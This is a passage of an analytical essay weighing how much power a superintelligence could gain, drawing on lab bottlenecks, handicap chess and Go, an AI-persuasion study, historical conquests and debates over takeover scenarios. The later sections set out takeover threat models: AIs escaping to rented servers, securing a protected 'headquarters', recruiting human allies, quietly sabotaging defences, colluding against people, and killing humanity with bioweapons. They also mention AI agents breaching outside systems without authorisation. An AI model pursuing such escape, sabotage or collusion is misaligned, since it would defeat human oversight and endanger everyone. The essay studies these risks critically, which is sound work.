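That ratio is possible in the right circumstances. Suppose that only one of a thousand compounds kills a certain bacterium and that each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. A cleverer researcher numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number in binary, using ten digits. She then prepares ten mixtures, the first containing every compound whose first digit is 1, the second containing every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the matching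 digit of the right compound's number is 1, and if not, it is 0. These ten tests replace hundreds and can all run at once, so the search takes a week instead of about ten years.

The search would still take at least a week, however clever the researchers were, unless someone found a faster test. Mixing the compounds would fail if several of them worked or if they interfered with one another. It also doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A project that needs five such week-long experiments takes at least five weeks, even with a million laboratories.

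People have missed ideas even when they had everything they needed. *Think Twice* points out that ancient civilisations had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight with people on board was in 1783. Its other main example, the claim that innovation ran three or four times faster during the Second World War, is weaker because it lists radar and jet aircraft among the inventions of those six years. Engineers had working radar by the mid-1930s, and the first jet flew a few days before the war began.

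Simulation could replace some experiments. The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies largely on computer models to check that its weapons would still work. But its scientists can compare those models with data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. Kelly objects that someone has to test a simulation against the real thing, which also takes time. Kelly is right about new subjects, but this is much less of a problem for an old subject with good records.

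A simulation can also be slower than the thing it simulates. Programs that follow every atom in a protein usually advance in steps of about 2 femtoseconds, so simulating one second of the protein's motion takes 5 × 10^14 steps. The best special-purpose computers take about a microsecond per step, so they would need about 16 years to simulate that second. A simpler model would run faster, but researchers would need experiments to find out whether it had left out something important.

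How quickly a machine could improve also depends on how soon it learned whether it was right. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts and finds that they too need prompt feedback to improve. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become reliably good at their jobs, while parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't. The first group faces similar problems repeatedly and soon finds out how it did. The paper doesn't conclude that people are near the best possible performance, even where prediction is hard. But a superintelligence could have trouble learning a job in which nobody ever discovers the right answer.

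### Mathematics and software

Mathematics should be the best case for pure thought, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. The results in 2026 fit this expectation. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and described the work in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Genewein and colleagues also credit AI with a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when something pushes on it. The proof concerns whether a solution can become infinite at a finite time.

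Many, but not all, of the 722 manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, the proof-checking program. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If that took a week for each manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to check them all. Other AI systems could help, but so far people decide which results matter, and the manuscripts arrived much faster than anyone could read them.

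Software is nearly as favourable a case. Genewein and colleagues mention the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A conversion has an unusually clear goal, because the new version should do whatever the old one did, while most software projects also have to find out what users want.

A broader study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

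A bottleneck could explain these numbers. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast but finished releases only 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that writing code was about 36% of the work. The rest might be design, testing, review and discussion. This estimate is rough because the 180% increase is the top of a range, and more activity doesn't always mean faster progress. Some of the extra code may also have improved existing products without leading to a release. Even so, the gap is striking in a field where experiments cost almost nothing.

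### Laboratory biology

Biology is slower partly because people have to do experiments by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI advice helps with this. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of virology-based tasks using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

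The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though this too could be chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial therefore rules out a huge benefit for beginners from mid-2025 models, but a useful benefit remains possible. The result may not apply to later models or to experienced scientists, who already have the manual skills the beginners lacked.

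Robots can take over some of that manual work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein, which an automated laboratory tested over six rounds. They said the best recipe cut the cost by 40%. The experiment combined several of the methods in *Think Twice*. It ran thousands of tests at once, used each round to choose the next, and avoided waiting for cells to grow by using only the protein-making machinery extracted from them. However, the companies assessed their own work, and the task had a single number to improve, which many biological questions lack.

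It can be hard to separate the role of thinking in a discovery from that of laboratory work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen replied that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude started with the results of years of research, and the time it took is weak evidence of how long the discovery would have taken without them.

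### Drug trials

Testing a drug on people is slower still. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine by 13 January 2020, days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. A superintelligence that designed it instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

Those days of design relied on years of earlier research, which an AI might have shortened. The eleven months were unusually fast because companies overlapped the stages of testing and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Defenders of superintelligence expect a machine to redesign processes in the same way. But researchers in the main trial still had to give about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then wait for enough of them to catch the disease.

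More effective drugs would need smaller trials. Suppose that 10% of patients with some illness die each year. If a drug cuts this to 8%, researchers need about 3,200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit within a year. If it cuts deaths to 5%, about 430 per group are enough. A superintelligence that designed much more effective drugs would therefore speed up testing too, even if it had no influence over the hospitals.

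Rare side effects set a different minimum trial size. To be 95% confident that a drug harms fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers need to give it to about 3,000 people and see no such harm. That number doesn't fall when the drug works better. An AI with an excellent model of the human body could argue that the test was unnecessary, but people would need evidence that the model was right about new drugs before skipping it. Harm that appears only after five years takes five years to observe directly, however many people take part.

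### Factories and robots

A machine that came up with a perfect design would still have to build it. Genewein and colleagues leave predictions about general-purpose robots out of their report, but Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, describes a physical counterpart of the intelligence explosion, in which robot factories build more robot factories.

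They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. With roughly today's physical technology, the robots and factories could double in number about once a year. Finally, machines build things at the molecular scale and multiply much faster, perhaps in days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

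Even if the number of robots doubled every year, the increase would be small at first. The world has roughly 5 million industrial robots, so there would be 40 million after three years, which is far fewer than the number of human workers, but about 5 billion after ten.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how demanding this is:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of equipment − wear

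In a typical rich country, all the buildings and equipment are worth about three years of output. If the country spent its entire output on more of them, and 5% of the stock wore out each year, the stock would grow by about 28% a year (1/3 − 0.05) and double in about two and a half years. To double every year, each unit of equipment would have to produce a little more than twice as much as it does now. That seems possible, since many factories stand idle at night and AI might run them better. But reinvesting everything would leave people nothing to live on, and the robots that replaced human workers would add to the equipment that has to double.

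The United States doubled its yearly production of military aircraft every year on average between 1940 and 1944, from about 6,000 to about 96,000. It did so partly by taking workers, metal and car factories from the rest of the economy. One industry can grow this way for a few years, but the whole economy can't, because there is nowhere else to take the resources from.

Construction times vary widely. The AI company xAI says it set up its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, in an existing factory building. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced cars within a year of breaking ground in 2019. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, took more than three years to go from construction to full production at its first factory in Arizona. Robots need data centres, factories and chips, so if they build copies of themselves, the slowest necessary step in production limits how fast they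 can multiply. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble robots for decades, but the parts and materials come from a long chain of other factories and mines.

Opening new mines may be the slowest step. S&P Global found that they take about 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Companies spend much of that time on exploration, studies, permits and finance, so better planning and faster decisions could shorten it a great deal. Recycling or substitute materials could also reduce the wait. An AI that ignored permit requirements could save still more time if nobody stopped it from mining.

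## How far greater skill makes up for fewer resources

In a conflict with people, a machine would have to use skill to make up for the factories, laboratories and armies its opponents already owned. Nobody can measure how much its skill would help in such a conflict, but board games offer a rough test because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces.

### Checkers and chess

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that neither side can force a win in checkers, a game with about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. As in tic-tac-toe, even a superintelligence could only draw against an opponent who made no mistakes. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, came close to perfection without a computer, losing fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years. A superintelligence could hardly have beaten him regularly on even terms, and it would probably have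 lost if it had started a piece down.

Greater skill can make up for far more in chess. In 2020 the chess engine Komodo played six games without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Smerdon, and lost five. Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to play with fewer pieces than its opponent. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes how quickly it improved. In March 2024, a version playing without a knight won only two of ten games against the grandmaster David Navara. That December, a version with a network trained for such games played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, and won six games, lost one and drew seven.

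The results depend heavily on how long the humans have to think. In this table, "3 + 2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela starts without | Human's time | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 + 2 | Liang, 2024 | 6, 4, 0 |
| A knight | 15 + 10 | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 14, 2, 2 |
| A knight | 60 + 30 | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, 2025 | 1, 5, 2 |
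| A rook | Mostly 3 + 2 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 90 + 30 | 17 players, from club level to international master, 2025 | 18, 8, 5 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the Lenderman result, and its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the rook results. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela, gave the Benjamin score in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. He isn't a neutral source, but many of the games are public.

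Benjamin's rating was about 200 points below Liang's, but he won his match, apparently because he had an hour per game. Leela improved a month later, so he might not win today. Kaufman estimates that at rook odds, Leela performs about 600 rating points worse at the slow time limit than at the fast one. A player rated 600 points above an opponent normally scores about 97%. At the slow time limit, Kaufman expects an even match if Leela starts without a knight against a strong grandmaster, or without a rook against an international master, the title below grandmaster.

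At fast time limits, even the best players struggle against the chess engine Leela when it starts with fewer pieces. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest fast players, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played hundreds of games, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, winning 20–14 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

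Leela wins these games because people make mistakes. A player who is a rook ahead and makes no serious errors should win, however good the engine is. Leela therefore avoids equal trades and keeps the position complicated. In Jerusalem, no one who started a rook ahead beat it with an accuracy below 97% by the chess site's measure, and some lost with 90 to 92%.

More calculation doesn't always help the engine. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a post from Leela's team, explains that they limit its search to match what its opponent is likely to see. Leela examined 20,000 positions per move on the first day against Benjamin and 30,000 in the remaining games, because he had time to see more. It examines only 800 when it gives up its queen. If the search assumed that opponents saw everything, there would be no reason to choose a trap that usually works. Leela's skill at these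 games is partly knowledge of human weakness, and by December 2025 its handicap versions had played more than a million games.

### Go

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game, then won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls this a human's first official series win over KataGo under these conditions.

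The match favoured Shin in other ways too. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. Shin tried to keep the game simple. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he put his chances below 10% if the game became a fight, and at 60 to 70% if he could reach the endgame. After winning, he said he still wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

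Three games are a small sample, but Shin's own estimate fits the result. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because he thought he couldn't win an even game and that three would give him the advantage. Other professionals have needed more. Yoonyoung lost every game in a series played mainly at three stones, according to the forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?*. Go players used to say that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect player. KataGo isn't perfect, so two stones is at best a lower bound on the gap between the best human play and perfect play.

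The gap can also shrink as the weaker player learns. Shin said he couldn't win any of his first practice games with a two-stone handicap against a program of similar strength, but began winning more as he prepared. The professional Park Jung-sang thinks that if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI, winning would have been difficult even with three stones.

A program can also be superhuman on average and still have a serious weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes programs that other researchers trained to exploit the Go program KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it, even when KataGo searched ahead a little. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine used a similar trick to win 14 of 15 games.

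### What games leave out

By the usual values, which give a pawn 1 and a queen 9, a chess engine that starts without a knight still has about 92% of its army, and one that starts without a queen has about 77%. An AI that had escaped onto a few rented servers would have a far smaller share of the world's resources. Leela couldn't beat a grandmaster if it started with only a king and two pawns, so we can't simply extend its results at small handicaps to handicaps of any size.

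Games may overstate the power of skill in other ways. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules. The engine can play and lose millions of practice games against itself, while a machine planning a takeover might get only one serious attempt. The engine's human opponent has no allies or help from other engines, and isn't allowed to switch the engine off.

But the rules also take away much of what a clever machine could do in the real world. Leela has to wait for its turn, so it can't use its speed to make extra moves. It can't buy back its rook, persuade an opposing bishop to change sides, or invent a new piece. Real conflicts allow equivalents of all these things. A general who is short of soldiers can hire more, and a laboratory can invent a new weapon during the war.

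Luck matters more outside games like chess and Go. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who group warfare with poker because in both, the best moves reliably improve your chances but the result stays very uncertain. The paper also gives an example of skill making up for missing information. In a US forecasting tournament, the best amateurs reportedly beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away.

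### Winning people over

A machine with no resources of its own could try to get people to share theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison so far of AI and skilled human persuaders, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

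The elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

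| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best ordinary people from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none was clearly better than the AI.

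The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it could supply. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage of speed than of quality, and the systems apparently didn't find arguments that no human could have thought of.

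In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

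These results are good evidence that AI can beat experts in short text conversations with strangers who have agreed to take part. They are much weaker evidence about getting people to act against their own interests, which is all Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers. People may also resist more when friends, colleagues or another AI argue the other side. The researchers point out that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that AI may have trouble reaching the people it targets.

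The number of conversations an AI can hold might matter more than its advantage in each one. Talking to ten million people for 14 minutes each would take human canvassers well over a thousand person-years, at 2,000 hours a year. An AI with enough chips could do it in a day. But those people would still have to agree to talk to it for that long, and nobody has shown that they would.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

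In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, used three conquests in which small forces defeated far larger ones as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515 with a few thousand men at most, and gained control of much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

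Kokotajlo argues that these men had a minuscule share of the world's resources and knew little about the places they attacked. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so, and he thinks they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. If those advantages were enough, an AI might not need to be vastly superior to people either.

Historians give much more credit to local allies and disease. In his 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall argues against the story that the conquest was the work of a handful of brilliant adventurers. He stresses that indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards on Cortés's own side. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, and he recovered largely because the Tlaxcalans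 took him in. Smallpox then killed the new Aztec emperor and a large part of the capital's population before the final siege.

Disease probably helped Pizarro too. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, seems to have killed the previous Inca emperor several years before, and his sons fought a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa had only just won the war when the Spaniards arrived. Capturing him didn't finish the conquest, since the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572. After readers objected that he had neglected disease, Kokotajlo added that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos and disruption.

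Afonso's conquests are better evidence for Kokotajlo, because the Portuguese didn't bring an epidemic that weakened their opponents. Their main advantage was in ships and guns. But a local Hindu privateer named Timoji encouraged the attack on Goa and supplied men for it, and the Portuguese mostly seized ports rather than large inland states. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, and a Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese in 1521.

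Kokotajlo's cases are also all successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. They had much the same weapons and training as Cortés's men. To estimate how often a small force with modest advantages succeeds, we would have to count the failures too, including expeditions that vanished without leaving good records.

There is also little reason to think that Spaniards were more intelligent than Aztecs. Their advantages were steel, horses, immunity to some diseases, and experience from earlier conquests in the Caribbean. The cases therefore tell us more about technology and circumstances than about intelligence. Still, the role of allies is not very comforting. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés for their own reasons, and an AI might likewise find governments or companies that wanted its help against a rival. It could then use their resources and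 would never have to fight a united humanity.

### Intelligence and leadership among people

More intelligent people are only somewhat more likely to lead, which may be evidence that intelligence doesn't easily turn into power. In 2004 Timothy Judge and colleagues combined 151 samples on intelligence and leadership and found a correlation of 0.27 after statistical corrections. With that correlation, a person who is more intelligent than 84% of people would, on average, rank above only about 61% of them in leadership. Intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership.

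In 2018 Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer matched the test scores of more than a million Swedish men, recorded at about age 18 for military service, with data on who later became a chief executive. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but almost none of the men who scored that high ran a large company. The executives stood out more on a combined measure that added height and an interview-based rating of traits such as emotional stability, with the median in the top 5%.

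These studies are a good reason to doubt that a slightly cleverer machine would automatically rise to the top. They are much weaker evidence about a machine far outside the human range. A correlation describes only the differences among the people measured, and everyone in the Swedish data had a human brain, thought at roughly human speed and could not copy himself. Among professional basketball players, for instance, height may be a poor guide to who scores most, but a team of ten-year-olds would still lose to any of those players.

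Intelligence tests are also a poor way to measure such a machine. An IQ score ranks a person among other people, so an IQ of 130 means doing better than about 98% of them, not thinking 30% better than average. A score of 1,000 has no clear meaning because nobody could hold that rank in any population, so extending the 0.27 correlation to such a score would be guesswork.

By Kaufman's estimate, the chess engine Leela can start without a rook against an international master and hold its own in a slow game. The human world champion could not expect to do that, so someone who had studied only human players might have concluded that no amount of skill could make up for a rook against an opponent that strong.

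The same gap in the evidence also weakens predictions that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. Extra intelligence might bring less and less power beyond the human level, just as extra skill brings nothing in checkers once both players are perfect, and we couldn't tell from studies of human leaders. People also choose their leaders partly for traits such as confidence and height. A machine might learn to imitate the confidence, but voters and company boards could still refuse to put it in charge. It would then have to persuade someone already in power or take control without being appointed.

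## How much power the arguments about danger need

A superintelligence wouldn't need unlimited power to conquer the Earth. It would only have to be stronger than the people living there. People who couldn't forecast next month's weather built every empire in history, so showing that a superintelligence couldn't forecast it either tells us little about whether it could build one. Nor would conquering the Earth show that its power was unlimited, since it would still have to wait for physical processes such as the growth of cell cultures.

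How much power an AI would need depends on the outcome. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that each step from an initial failure to one of these outcomes needs its own evidence. A financial crash or a regional war, for example, wouldn't kill everyone, because people live far apart and adapt. People might lose influence without any attack, by handing AI more and more decisions until they could no longer take them back.

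| Outcome | What an AI would need | What it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Access to something that matters | Being more intelligent than people |
| Collapse of civilisation | Enough destructive power to prevent recovery | Surviving the collapse itself |
| World domination | The strength to beat every rival and stay ahead | Exact predictions, or ways around physical limits |
| Omnipotence | The ability to bring about anything possible | Nothing |

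In 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. These incidents show that AI can cause harm without being superintelligent, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI could dominate the world.

### Three hundred million ordinary minds

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without superintelligence, by which he means they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He asks readers to suppose that people have, for some reason, built AI systems with roughly human abilities that work together to overthrow humanity, and then considers who would win.

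His argument starts with numbers. He imagines a system, arriving around 2036, that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Adapting estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions of them.

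The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that training a model takes far more computing than running it. If training took a thousandth as much computing and each copy still needed the same amount to run, there would be only about 300,000 copies, roughly the population of a medium-sized city.

People could still try to switch the servers off. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would therefore want a "headquarters", a property where they could run safely. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't necessarily help, because the world would then be full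 of chips on which a single escaped AI could copy itself.

The AIs in this story do nothing that people couldn't do in principle, but the story depends heavily on its premise. Three hundred million workers with no land or weapons are not obviously stronger than eight billion people who have both, so the AIs would have to gain resources before anyone stopped them. They would also have to stay united. When critics suggest that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would balance one another, Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. That comparison is right if the AIs all take the same side, but not if a third of them side with humans.

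He expects some warning signs, but compares them to those before a revolution, when people start fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. The comparison is reasonable, although many revolutions fail because an informer talks. The essay deliberately leaves open why AIs would want to overthrow us, so it supports only the claim that if a huge population of AIs did turn against us together, they might win without being smarter than we are.

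### A lead, resources and a slow response

A decisive strategic advantage requires more than the ability to do great damage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that domination, unlike destruction, may require being safe from future attacks. An advantage can also become outdated, since a technology that could have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. To gain such an advantage, an AI would need a large lead over its rivals, enough resources to use that lead, and opponents who failed to respond in time.

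Whether a lead widens depends on the kind of growth. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained that exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose two AI projects follow the same curve, six months apart, and ability at first grows by 10% a year. With exponential growth, the leader is always about 1.05 times as capable as its rival. If growth follows the r = 2 equation, which reaches infinity after ten years, the leader is 1.1 times as capable after five years, 1.5 times after nine, and 6 times after 9.9.

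Ord likewise warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A ceiling on ability would limit how long the leader's advantage lasted. If both projects reached the same ceiling, a rival six months behind would catch up six months after the leader reached it, unless the leader had used that time to stop the rival.

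A capable machine also has to get chips, money, factories or weapons. Bostrom's six superpowers are mostly ways of getting them. Evidence from games and persuasion suggests that skill can make up for some shortage of resources, though nobody knows how much.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a big military lead may not be enough to dominate the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. But in mid-1946 it had only about nine, and the Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed more than 20 million of its people. The United States didn't try to dominate the world by force, and it's doubtful that it could have.

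According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage, including caution about risk, don't apply to machines. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss to double it, because a second house is worth less to them than the first. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would take that bet at any odds better than even. Such a preference would make an attack more likely without improving its chance of success.

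### When the defenders have AI too

The most thorough debate over whether people could respond in time is about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs merge into a single system called Consensus-1, which covers open land with factories over a few months. Then, in mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

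In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI "godlike" powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, although medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in our buildings.

He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together they would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), which might be just enough to stop measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. These numbers are guesses, and the total applies only if everyone gets the protection. If each measure worked in only a random half of encounters, the combined reduction would be about 2.9-fold, and measles would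 keep spreading.

But the defence can be useful without saving everyone. Buterin argues that a good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. Suppose the AI controls 90% of what it wants, would gain the rest if an attack succeeded, and would lose everything if the attack failed. Even with no aversion to risk, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. The deterrent would be weaker if the AI expected people to take away its position anyway.

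Buterin says his defences would work only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, not puppets of Consensus-1, run physical security.
- Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He is unsure about the first and more hopeful than most about the others. A secret bug-finding AI would favour attackers, but if everyone had one, developers could find the bugs before releasing their software. He adds that if millions of superintelligent copies couldn't produce secure code for critical systems, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. He wants people to be protected against persuasion by a personal AI that checks what the stronger one tells them. Giving these to officials and other key decision-makers might be enough at first.

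Most of Kokotajlo's reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) is about who would build these defences. In the scenario, nobody has learned how to make a very capable AI loyal, so there is no trustworthy second-strongest AI. The leading company has probably absorbed or crushed its rivals, and its AIs could quietly sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. He also argues that surviving an attack isn't enough to win a war. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to robot armies built by the world's two largest economies. By then, he writes, the AIs are "the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". A chess engine giving odds, by contrast, has more skill but fewer pieces.

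Kokotajlo concedes that events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that more time would allow better defences. He also shares Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI and hoping it is friendly. But he thinks a lead of six months is probably too much for defenders to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

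Tom Davidson, who wrote about robot factories for Forethought, answers in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems manageable because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. He also doubts that sabotage would be easy to hide. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for another 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo replies that outsiders could already make a similar list of reforms to stop AI companies from gathering too much power, but that the companies ignore most of them and people can't agree on whether that is sinister. He accepts that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be better placed, but in his scenario the leadership trusts it.

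The slow construction Davidson points to could either hinder or help an AI seeking power. An AI can't seize factories that nobody has built, but it could wait while people build them and put it in charge, as Karnofsky expects them to do for profit. Slow construction also delays the defenders' air filters. It gives people more time to respond, but they will use that time only if they notice a threat.

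Spreading power over many AIs helps only if they don't cooperate against people. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks several disloyal superintelligences would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. A commenter suggests that one might betray the others if people offered it a better share. Another replies that people couldn't enforce such a bargain, so the AI would break it once it no longer needed them. Davidson thinks people have an advantage, since they can use courts and laws to make promises they intend to keep, while an AI that is breaking the law to seize power is a less credible partner. This is speculation about the motives of systems that nobody has built, so it can't show that either alliance is likely.

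### What goes wrong if we assume unlimited power

People who assume that a superintelligence could do anything tend to conclude that every safeguard is useless, including restricting its access, protecting power stations and keeping rival systems available. On this view, the only hope is that the first superintelligence turns out to be kind. Buterin worries that this reasoning encourages well-meaning people to help one company win the race, which could remove the rivals that might restrain a bad winner.

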